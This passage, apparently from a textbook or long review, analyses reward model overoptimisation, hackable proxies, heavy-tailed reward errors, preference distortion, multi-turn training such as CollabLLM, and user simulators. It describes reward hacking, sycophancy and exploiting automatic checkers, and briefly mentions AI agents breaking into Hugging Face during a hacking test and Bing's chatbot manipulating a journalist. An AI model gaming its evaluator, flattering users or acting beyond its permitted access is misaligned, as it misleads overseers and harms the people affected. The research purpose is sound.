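Following the gap through training would take a great many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of people. Their "gold" standard was a reward model with 6 billion weights from the InstructGPT project, and they counted whichever reply got the higher gold score as better. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on up to 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they optimised policies against the proxies and measured the gold score along the way.

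They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n replies from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from ordinary sampling is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. In both cases the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. With d the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

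best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd),

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. (This β is unrelated to the one in DPO.) Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it later predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

In an invented case with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, where the gold score is 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25. This is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. With 60,000 samples, the gold score falls to 1.16, even though the winner's proxy score is higher than with 1,400.

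The curve for reinforcement learning peaks where ln d = α/β − 1. The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method, so the best-of-n values should not be reused here, though they would put the peak at about 3,000 nats. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve and to overoptimise. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimised.

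Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score fell less steeply. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat guessing. Making four passes over the same comparisons did not help. A larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence without improving the gold score. Its effect resembled stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

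Gao and colleagues think the fall in true score comes mainly from replies unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. Then replies with a proxy score 2 above the mean have a true score 1 above the mean on average, and those at 4 have a true score of 2. The true score keeps rising with the proxy score, at half the rate.

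Gao and colleagues also list some of the answers that the proxy scored highest for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the top answer was "A sponge". With 100, it was a muddled sentence about tornadoes, and the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's, though most people would disagree with that ranking. The experiment measures how far a small reward model departs from a large one. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, it leaves out any difference between the labels and what people intend.

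### More data, and methods with no reward model

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple formula for the effect of more comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one in which the largest possible gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of ln M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows.

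The argument treats the true reward of each possible reply as an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation s. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and any other reply is on average no better than a random one. The best of 2M draws is, on average, at most s√(2 ln 2M) above the mean, or slightly more after technical corrections. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M, so it raises this limit by only about 41%. A separate argument limits the gain to s√(2K), where K is the KL allowance. Together, the two limits imply that the KL allowance should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller allowance wastes comparisons, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

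In their experiments, the gold model had 70 billion weights and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the peak gold score each time. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Only the larger proxies gave clear evidence for √(ln M) over ln M. The close fit supports the formula more than the explanation behind it, which assumes independent draws, because real reward models generalise from one reply to similar ones. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy, and they leave human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

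DPO also overoptimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard for DPO and similar methods. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning described the rise and fall in win rate well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not remove the overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models with a small KL allowance, relied more on simple features such as length. The overoptimisation seems to come from the limited set of comparisons that both DPO and reward models learn from.

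### When can a proxy never mislead?

These curves describe particular proxies, and don't settle whether any proxy is safe to optimise without limit. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, improving the proxy can never make the true reward worse.

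In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot follows a fixed list of rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy can also misrank options by ignoring differences in how much each room is worth. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3, a proxy that counts them equally ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above cleaning only the kitchen (worth 3).

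The safe proxy in this example stops being safe once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward, while one that always cleans the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. Suppose the available policies include some policy and every policy whose probabilities are close enough to its own. Then a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the available policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. The same limit applies when only policies that already score well are considered.

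For a finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues reached the more hopeful conclusion that there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' *visit counts*, which record how often each policy takes each action in each situation, must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, the visit counts always lie on one line, so if the true reward favours one policy, any unhackable proxy that isn't constant must favour it too.

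The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. A language model with a length limit meets both conditions if the situation is the whole text so far. But a network has far fewer weights than there are possible texts, so it cannot make every small change to its probabilities, and the theorem does not strictly cover the policies that a single network can represent. A learned reward can still be hackable over those policies, because it only has to rank two of them in the wrong order. A reward model that gets a quarter or more of comparisons wrong is likely to do so.

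The more serious objection is that the definition is too strict. It counts a policy with a low proxy score and a high true reward as a problem, even if training would never reach it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change on the way. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan call the definition "clearly too restrictive" in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). A hackable proxy also doesn't always lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxies for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. The theorem rules out a guarantee for nearly all proxies, but it doesn't estimate how much harm a given amount of training will do.

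### Rare replies with enormous errors

A KL penalty discourages a policy from moving away from the reference policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that whether this reduces the harm from moving to replies that the reward model misjudges depends on how common extreme errors are. In the paper, the proxy reward is the true value plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

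Suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed. Errors above 100,000 then occur once in 10¹⁵ replies. A policy that produces them once in 10,000 replies, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by about 15. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.0024 nats. Nearly all its replies are unchanged, so users gain nothing. If the probability of an error above t were e⁻ᵗ, which is light-tailed, the same change would raise the average reward by about 10, but the KL divergence would be about 10 nats. In the heavy-tailed case, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

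They also proved that weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit.

To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 replies from a chat model roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for nonsense sequences with very high scores. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in reward. A language model with a length limit can produce only finitely many texts, so the reward errors on those texts can't be strictly heavy-tailed, although they could look heavy-tailed over the range that matters.

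If errors were independent of a reply's true quality, these light-tailed reward models would not overoptimise, yet Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that replies with large errors also tend to be bad replies, though OpenAI's reward models may simply have had heavier tails than the open ones. Replacing independence with the weaker assumption that errors average zero at every level of quality does not rule out overoptimisation, even when the errors are light-tailed. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, these conditions hold but only middling replies have any error. The very highest scores then go mostly to middling replies whose errors raise their scores, and the average true value of the selected replies falls back to where it started. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why reinforcement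 learning from human feedback has worked as well as it has.

### When users want different things

So far we have assumed one true reward, but V is an average over users with different goals. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how this difference affects training. In its model, each user has a private value u(y) for every reply y, and prefers y to y′ with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(y′))), as in a Bradley-Terry model. A large β means that the user nearly always picks the reply they value more. The *distortion* of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value of the policy that the method produces. A distortion of 1 means that the policy achieves the best average value even in the worst case.

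Suppose 60% of readers value an upbeat article at 0.6 and a calm one at 0.5, while the other 40% value them at 0 and 1. The upbeat article is worth 0.36 on average and the calm one 0.70. With β = 10, the 60% often choose the calm article because they value the two almost equally, so only 44% of all comparisons favour the upbeat one. A reward model fitted to these comparisons correctly ranks the calm article higher. With β = 50, almost everyone picks their own favourite, so 60% of comparisons favour the upbeat article and the reward model wrongly ranks it higher. Training then favours the upbeat article, which has about half the average value of the calm one. More consistent users (higher β) make the problem worse because their choices contain less information about how strongly they feel.

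Gölz and colleagues proved that the lowest distortion any method can guarantee is about β/2. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this. It looks for a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons, rather than using a single score. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback does worse. With a limit on the KL divergence, its distortion is exponentially worse, or unbounded if the compared pairs are not independent draws from one distribution.

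The central assumption holds, because users of language models differ and the standard procedure pools their comparisons into one score. However, each person's choices may not follow a Bradley-Terry model, and developers who mix replies from several models or select informative pairs may well break the independence condition. The figures are also worst cases. They show that a large loss is possible even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, but the typical loss could be much smaller. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion is when the pairs come from the reference policy.

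### Does each training signal fail in its own way?

Human comparisons are now one of several signals developers use. In 2026 an alignment researcher proposed a taxonomy of four signals, each with a characteristic failure.

| Training signal | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|
| Imitation of existing text | Human vices present in the text, such as spite and jealousy |
| Human approval | Flattery, or sycophancy |
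| An automatic checker, such as software tests | Passing the check by means that the user never intended |
| Approval from another language model | Work that looks better than it is |

The example for imitation was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. The example for automatic checkers was the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Most current models go through several of these training stages, and we can't tell from a single incident which stage caused it. The signals also mix, because a model trained to imitate the output of another that learned to exploit its checker can pick up the exploits by imitation alone.

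One reader objected that the last three rows describe a single mechanism. In each, an evaluator's score stands in for the real aim, and the model learns to exploit whatever the evaluator misses. Imitation differs because it has no evaluator to exploit. The objection seems right, and it fits the theory above, which applies whether a person, a program or a language model supplies the score. Separate rows are still useful to a developer because evaluators have different weaknesses. Flattery can sway a human judge but not a software test, and a human judge rarely checks every line of code.

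When a model starts exploiting loopholes also depends on more than the type of signal. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems, using automatic checks with known loopholes, and noted when at least half of the sampled solutions first exploited one. With the same starting model, this point moved substantially when they changed the order of the problems, the number of solutions sampled for each problem or the learning rate. It also varied between repeats of the same run. Starting models that cheated more often did not always reach it sooner.

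The same reader suggested testing the taxonomy on tasks graded by both an automatic checker and a language-model judge. If each signal has its own failure, some bad solutions should exploit the tests and others should mislead the judge. If one mechanism causes all the failures, most bad solutions should pass the tests and look reasonable to the judge but still not do what the user needed.

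## What changes when a model is trained on whole interactions?

The objectives described so far score a finished text or a single reply. But users often spread a task over several messages, and a reply that looks good by itself can make the rest of the conversation worse. Some researchers therefore base the reward for a reply on how the conversation goes afterward.

### What models lose when a task arrives in pieces

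*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) gave models the same tasks in one message and split across several. One task is a school maths problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The hourly rate, the target and the melting come later, one per message. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours, but the right answer is five.

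The researchers split about 600 instructions in this way. The tasks were writing Python functions, database queries and calls to other software, solving maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising sets of documents. Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times under each of three conditions: the original instruction in one message, all the pieces listed in one message, and one piece per turn. In the third condition, a language model played the user and chose which piece to reveal next.

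Every model did worse on every task when the pieces of an instruction arrived one at a time, with scores falling by an average of 39% compared with the original instruction. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 96.6 to 72.6 out of 100 on Python functions and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. With all the pieces in one message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The scoring counted the best answer a model gave at any point in the conversation, so it even favoured the split version.

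Most of the drop in performance came from inconsistency between runs. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile) with its bad ones (the 10th). Good runs scored 16% lower in conversation than with the full instruction in one message, but the difference between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models tended to propose a complete solution too early, fill in the missing details with guesses, and build on their own wrong answers. Warning a model that the user would reveal the task over several turns improved results by only about 1%. Repeating all the earlier information at every turn improved them by 15 to 20%, which still left them below the single-message results.

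Laban and colleagues believe that real conversations go worse than their simulated ones, because the simulated user always ends up supplying everything the model needs. They may be right, but a real user can also point out a mistake, while the simulated user mainly revealed the next piece of information. A program can also score the answers to all the tasks, which is less true of a newsletter article.

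Newer models still have the problem. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports a retest by Laban's team in which the drop shrank from 39% to 33%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the new one uses accuracy with all the pieces listed in a single message as its baseline. Against that baseline, the old drop was about 36%, so the improvement is about 3 points rather than 6.

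Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, on the same kinds of task. In 977 of 2,989 pairs of model and instruction, the model did clearly worse in conversation than with complete instructions. How well a model did with complete instructions did not predict how much worse it did in conversation. The drop seems to be smaller in question answering. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, found that the average score of ten models fell by 17% when they answered from memory and by 11.7% when they could search documents using everything the user had said.

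*ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses patients' own follow-up questions, also provides some evidence. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second, but the second question may simply be harder.

These tests show that the models could do the tasks in Laban's experiment but often failed when a user spread the information over several turns. None of the tests varies how the models were trained, so they cannot establish that single-turn rewards cause this drop in performance.

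### When is a question worth asking?

A model can avoid guessing by asking the user what she wants. Suppose the woman with the newsletter is equally likely to want an article for patients or for staff, and her request does not show which. If the model writes the article immediately, it picks the right readers half the time. If it picks the wrong ones, she corrects it, and the second attempt succeeds with probability 0.7. The chance of ending up with a good article is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. If the model asks first, the chance is 0.95.

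Let a good article be worth 1, and let each extra turn cost her c in the same units. Answering at once needs an extra turn only half the time, so the two policies are worth

answer: 0.85 − 0.5c,

ask: 0.95 − c.

Asking is better only if c is below 0.2. A rater who sees only the first reply may prefer the article even when c is zero.

The threshold depends heavily on the other numbers. Laban's results suggest that models recover badly from a wrong start, and if the second attempt succeeded with probability 0.4 instead of 0.7, asking would be better for any c below 0.5. If the model guessed the right readers 80% of the time and still recovered with probability 0.7, asking would be worthwhile only for c below 0.0125. So a model should ask less as it gets better at guessing or at repairing its mistakes.

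Training on whole conversations requires a value for the cost c, which nobody can look up. Suppose a developer sets c at 0.05, but a user is in a hurry and her real cost is 0.3. The trained model asks, and she gets 0.65 when answering at once would have given her 0.70. If the developer instead assumes 0.3 and her real cost is 0.05, the model answers at once and she gets 0.825 instead of 0.90.

The effort required of the user also varies within a conversation, since answering a yes-or-no question takes seconds and reading a 900-word draft takes minutes. The weight on effort is therefore an imperfect proxy. If it is too low, training can produce a model that keeps asking questions, and the model's score on the training objective will still improve.

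### A hidden document and six edits

*Interactive Text Generation* (Faltings, Galley and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to train on interactions, avoided most of these choices by fixing the user's goal in advance. A simulated user has a goal document G that the model cannot see. The user and the model take turns editing a draft, starting from a blank page. At the start of each round, the user compares the model's latest draft A with G, and they stop if the similarity score s(A; G) is above 1 − δ, where δ is the user's tolerance. Otherwise the user makes a few edits and the model writes a new draft. The result counts as better if the final score is higher and there are fewer rounds.

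The user can only insert, delete or replace single words. The simulator aligns the draft with the goal document, lists the edits that would turn the draft into the goal, and makes a few of them, for example those that insert the most informative words. Faltings and colleagues compare this to supplying a gradient that points towards the goal.

The model learns by imitation with DAgger, which needs no human expert here because the right answer is always G. The loss is the average of −log π(G | drafts so far). Most of the drafts come from the expert at first and from the model later, so the model learns to continue from its own bad guesses.

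In one example, the goal was a news sentence about the restart of the Large Hadron Collider, and the user's first edit supplied only "(LHC)". The model's output described the LHC as a space telescope near Mars. After seeing this error, the user could focus the next edits on the words that mattered, and after a few rounds the model produced a sentence about the collider and its two-year shutdown.

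The main experiment measured how much this back-and-forth helps. The user made six edits, either all at once, in two rounds of three, or in three rounds of two. Each goal was a single sentence from a summary of a news article. The text produced in three rounds scored about 7 points higher than the one-round text on BLEU (counting single words) and about 4 points higher on BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity. In 1,000 comparisons with five raters each, raters judged the three-round text closer in meaning to the goal 53.5% of the time and the one-round text closer 36.9% of the time. They slightly preferred the one-round text for fluency, by 44.0% to 40.9%.

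Since the user makes six edits either way, the gain must come from the timing. The model can infer some words without help, which leaves the user's edits for others. But with three rounds, the user also has to read two intermediate drafts, and the comparison doesn't count that effort.

A fixed goal document also leaves out much of what makes real requests difficult. The woman who realises she wants 400 words only after seeing 900 has no goal document when she starts. Many different articles would satisfy her, but the score rewards closeness to one of them. Faltings and colleagues note that their framework could instead use several goal documents or a general measure of usefulness. Their simulated user never makes a mistake or changes its mind, and because the model can only submit drafts, it can't learn to ask questions.

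### Scoring a reply by the conversations it leads to

CollabLLM, the source of the optimism example, allows the model to ask. Wu and colleagues give each reply a *multiturn-aware reward*. Let h be the conversation up to the user's latest message, m the model's reply and g the user's hidden goal. The reward is

MR(m | h, g) = E[ R*(h, m, f | g) ],

where f is a random continuation of the conversation after m, and R* scores the whole conversation. This resembles the definition of V, starting from the middle of a conversation and with a computable score in place of what the conversation is really worth. For a conversation t, that score is approximately

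R*(t | g) = S(final answer in t, reference answer for g) − min(λ × tokens in t, 1) + judge's score for t.

The first term measures success at the task. For documents, it is the BLEU similarity to an existing article; for code, whether the program passes its tests; and for mathematics, whether the answer is correct. The second term penalizes the text the user has to read and write. The third term is a score between 0 and 1 from a language model that judges qualities such as how engaging the assistant is.

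The average over continuations comes from *forward sampling*, in which a second language model with access to g plays the user and the conversation continues for up to w more turns. The main experiments used w = 2 and three samples for each reply. Wu and colleagues then trained a Llama-3.1 model with 8 billion weights on the results. For DPO, the reply with the higher reward becomes the chosen one in a pair. They also used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses the rewards directly.

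One of the paper's coding examples shows how look-ahead changes the ranking. The user asks for a Python function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides the function immediately, but the function also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user never requested. The other asks about the user's preferences first. A judge of helpfulness preferred the first reply. Both scored zero on the task, because the first was wrong and the second contained no solution. The multiturn-aware reward was much higher for the question, which led to a correct function within the next two turns.

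To test look-ahead more generally, Wu and colleagues trained models for the document task with windows of one, two and three turns. They compared these with models trained on three rewards that consider only the immediate reply: judged helpfulness, the task score alone, and the full sum of task, cost and judge terms with w = 0. The last is the fairest comparison because it differs only in look-ahead. Larger windows generally gave better documents, shorter conversations and higher interactivity, and the immediate rewards did worse. Wu and colleagues chose two turns because longer simulations require more computation.

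The newsletter example suggests why a short window can be enough. With no look-ahead, writing the article at once scores 0.5 and asking scores 0. With one more exchange included, writing at once scores 0.85 and asking scores 0.95, before any penalty for effort.

The penalty for user effort shows how arbitrary such a weight can be. Wu and colleagues set λ at 0.0001 per token for documents and 0.0005 for code and mathematics, so reading 1,000 tokens adds a penalty of 0.1 for documents and 0.5 for the other two. They chose the smaller value because documents vary a lot in length and a larger λ would make the penalty reach its limit of 1 too easily, not because a writer's time is worth less than a programmer's. With the larger value, the penalty reaches that limit at 2,000 tokens. Before training, the model's messages in a maths conversation totalled 3,400 tokens on average, so towards the end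 of such a conversation further text adds no penalty.

### Large percentages and small differences

CollabLLM improved task performance by 18.5% and interactivity by 46.3% on average, according to the paper's summary. The table compares the version trained with online DPO against the better of two baselines, the original Llama model and the same model prompted to ask questions and be proactive. The prompted model was the better baseline on all six measures.

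| Task and measure | Best baseline | CollabLLM | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, BLEU | 35.0 | 36.8 | 1.8 | 5.1% |
| Code, share passing tests | 11.0 | 13.0 | 2.0 | 18.2% |
| Mathematics, share correct | 12.5 | 16.5 | 4.0 | 32.0% |
| Documents, interactivity | 62.0 | 92.0 | 30.0 | 48.4% |
| Code, interactivity | 33.7 | 52.0 | 18.3 | 54.3% |
| Mathematics, interactivity | 46.0 | 60.0 | 14.0 | 30.4% |

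The 18.5% is the average of the first three relative gains. The average absolute gain is only 2.6 points, and the trained model still failed more than four fifths of the coding and maths problems. The largest relative gain, in mathematics, comes from 200 problems. If each problem counted once, the trained model solved 33 and the baseline 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All three scores improved, which is mildly reassuring. With PPO, the gains were larger for documents (a score of 38.5) and code (14.0) but almost disappeared in mathematics (13.0).

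The interactivity gains are much larger, but they are weaker evidence that users benefit. Under the judge's instructions, an assistant that "asks all relevant questions" gets top marks, and training rewarded much the same quality. A high score therefore shows mainly that J went up. The reported average is also slightly inconsistent, because the 36.4% relative gain for mathematics is measured against the unprompted model (44.0). Against the better baseline, the gain is 30.4%, which lowers the average to 44.4%.

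The reduction in length is easier to interpret. The assistant's messages were 8% shorter for documents, 13% shorter for code and 18% shorter for mathematics, so the extra questions did not make conversations longer overall.

Wu and colleagues took the version trained on coding and tested it on questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the original model. But it answered only 72.3% of the unambiguous questions directly, down from 90.4%, so unnecessary questions became almost three times as common. The model learned to tell the two kinds of question apart to some extent. Whether users benefit overall depends on how many of their requests are ambiguous and how much unnecessary questions annoy them.

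### The study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues also tested CollabLLM with 201 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with CollabLLM or one of the two baselines, without knowing which. Participants first made some notes, then had at least eight exchanges with the assistant, and afterwards rated the document and the interaction from 1 to 10.

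The paper reports that CollabLLM increased user satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%. In Microsoft's post about the project, Wu and colleagues report gains of 0.12 points for the document and 0.14 for the interaction, and 129 seconds less time spent. The two sets of figures can be reconciled, but they give rather different impressions.

The 17.6% appears to be a difference in percentage points, since 56.9% of participants rated their document 9 to 10 with CollabLLM, compared with 39.3% with the original model. The 0.12 is the difference in average rating between CollabLLM and the better of the two baselines. CollabLLM's documents averaged 8.50, so that baseline must have averaged about 8.38, and the improvement is about 1.4%. A modest shift in ratings can move many ratings above a cut-off at 9, particularly when most were already close to it. The share of participants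 who rated their document at least "good" barely differed, at 91.4% with CollabLLM and 88.5% with the original model.

A saving of 129 seconds, or 10.4%, implies sessions of just under 21 minutes, which is plausible. The saving was 15.6% compared with the prompted baseline. Participants complained that this baseline repeated questions, though one also said CollabLLM had asked for information they had already given.

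The study's percentages match 33 of 58 participants with CollabLLM and 24 of 61 with the original model. If those were the counts, the difference is borderline statistically significant. The study also required eight exchanges, so an assistant that wrote a perfect article in two would have saved its user nothing. This favours assistants that make good use of a long conversation. Neither baseline had any further training, so the result can't separate the effect of look-ahead from the effect of fine-tuning on these tasks. The experiment with different windows does separate them, but only with simulated users. Still, the participants were real people with no access to the training reward, and with CollabLLM their ratings improved and their sessions got shorter.

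### Which turn deserves the credit?

A score for a whole conversation doesn't show which replies contributed to it, a problem researchers call *credit assignment*. Suppose a conversation has five replies and ends in success. Applying the policy gradient to the final score multiplies the update for every reply by the same number, so a good question in the first turn and a useless one in the third both become more likely. Over many conversations, the useless question gets no credit on average, but the estimates are noisy, and longer conversations make them noisier.

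CollabLLM holds the conversation fixed up to one point, tries several replies there, and simulates what follows each of them. Wu and colleagues argue that earlier methods, which reward completed conversations, only learn correlations between replies and outcomes. This is a fair criticism of methods that learn from a fixed set of recorded conversations. When the policy generates its own conversations, however, the policy gradient already points in the right direction on average, and comparing replies at the same point makes it less noisy.

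Some noise remains when each reply is judged by a few simulated continuations. In the newsletter example, asking succeeds 95% of the time and answering 85% of the time. If we simulate three continuations of each, as CollabLLM did, and ignore any penalty for extra turns, asking scores higher only 34% of the time, answering scores higher 9% of the time, and the two tie 57% of the time. A model can still learn from these comparisons because the errors partly cancel over thousands of them, but a single comparison is weak evidence of which reply was better.

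The user's next message is a much easier signal to collect, since it arrives immediately and needs no simulation. For example, a developer could subtract a point whenever the next message corrects the model. In the newsletter case, answering at once would then score −0.5 on average, because half the articles would be written for the wrong readers. Asking a question would score 0, because the user merely answers it. This signal therefore favours asking, however much of the user's time it takes. A rater who sees only the first reply makes the opposite error. A look-ahead value avoids both errors, at least if the simulation is accurate. Here, the value of asking minus the value of answering is (0.95 − c) − (0.85 − 0.5c) = 0.10 − 0.5c, which is positive when the penalty for using the user's time, c, is below 0.2 and negative when it is above 0.2.

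*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* studies credit assignment by looking for the replies that did damage. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse than it did with the complete instruction. They replaced one earlier reply at a time with the word "Acknowledged", replayed the user's recorded messages, and let the model write its later replies again. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, although most replacements changed nothing.

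That probably overestimates how often a single bad reply was to blame. On the tasks with pass-or-fail scores, all the selected conversations had failed, so replacing a reply couldn't lower the score, and each conversation got about six tries. When the researchers replaced all the earlier replies in 2,973 conversations, most of which they had not selected for failure, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method also can't measure the value of a good question, because it keeps the user's messages fixed. A good question helps by getting a useful answer from the user, and that answer stays in the transcript when the question is replaced.

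*Found in Conversation* (2026) largely avoids having to divide credit among the turns. It trains a model to give, in the last turn, the answer it would give if it had all the information in one message. For the earlier turns, it uses ordinary training on examples to teach the model to wait. On Laban's tasks, this closed most of the performance gap between conversations and single messages for several small models, though the tests used only about 100 instructions per task. The models could already produce the answers when given all the information, but they lacked the habit of waiting for it. The experiment is better evidence about causes than tests of finished models, because it changes only the training.

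But waiting does almost no harm on those tasks, because the simulated user will supply the next piece whatever the model does. The woman with the newsletter may have said everything she intends to in her first message. If the model waits for more, she has used a turn and still has no article.

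## Do gains against simulated users carry over to people?

Training on whole conversations requires someone to write the user's messages. In the main experiment discussed here, a single training run used about 100,000 conversations. Writing five messages for each would have taken people more than 10,000 hours, at 78 seconds a message (the median in the same project's human study). Developers therefore have a language model play the user, and this user simulator becomes part of the training objective.

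Suppose a simulator S writes the user's messages u₁, u₂ and so on, and the policy π writes the replies a₁, a₂ and so on. For a user with goal g, the probability of a conversation t is

P(t | g) = S(u₁ | g) π(a₁ | u₁) S(u₂ | u₁, a₁, g) π(a₂ | u₁, a₁, u₂) …

and J(π) is the average of a computable score R(t, g) over such conversations. The user objective V has people in place of S, and the conversation's real worth U in place of R. Training changes only the π factors, but S determines how often each of them comes up. If S never sends an irritable one-word message, J does not depend on how the model answers one. R usually comes from another language model, so both the conversation and its score can be wrong.

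A simulator can even make the worse policy look better. In the newsletter example, suppose an extra turn reduces the value to the user by 0.05. If every user answers the question, asking about the readers first is worth 0.90 and writing at once is worth 0.825. If one real user in ten closes the window instead and gets nothing, the chance of a good article after asking falls from 0.95 to 0.855, and asking is worth only 0.855 − 0.05 = 0.805. Training against a simulator that always answers would still teach the model to ask.

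### One assistant, four simulated users

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same assistant against different simulators and kept everything else the same. The assistant was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open chat model with 3 billion weights. They trained it by reinforcement learning on conversations of up to five exchanges. Two larger language models rated each conversation for helpfulness from 0 to 10, and the average rating was the reward. The raters and the simulator could see a short summary of the user's goal, but the assistant could not.

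All four simulators used the same 14-billion-weight model:

- Plain role-play: a prompt, adapted from CollabLLM, tells the model to act as a user who makes little effort and occasional mistakes. The model writes every message, including the first.
- Role-play with real openings: the first message comes from a real conversation, and the model writes the rest.
- Role-play with personas: this adds a randomly chosen manner, such as impatience or careless typing.
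- Fine-tuned: the first message is again real, but the later ones come from a model trained to predict what users wrote in WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's models. The training set had 268,636 conversations.

The plain role-play assistant's score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 with the simulator used to train it. The researchers then recruited 283 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement for at least five turns. At each turn, they chose between side-by-side replies from two anonymous assistants, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply.

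People chose the plain role-play assistant over the original one 50.6% of the time, with ties counted as half (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%). So a 20-point gain in simulation brought no measurable gain with people. They modestly preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, which won 58.1% of its comparisons with the original (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% against the plain role-play assistant (53.4% to 61.1%).

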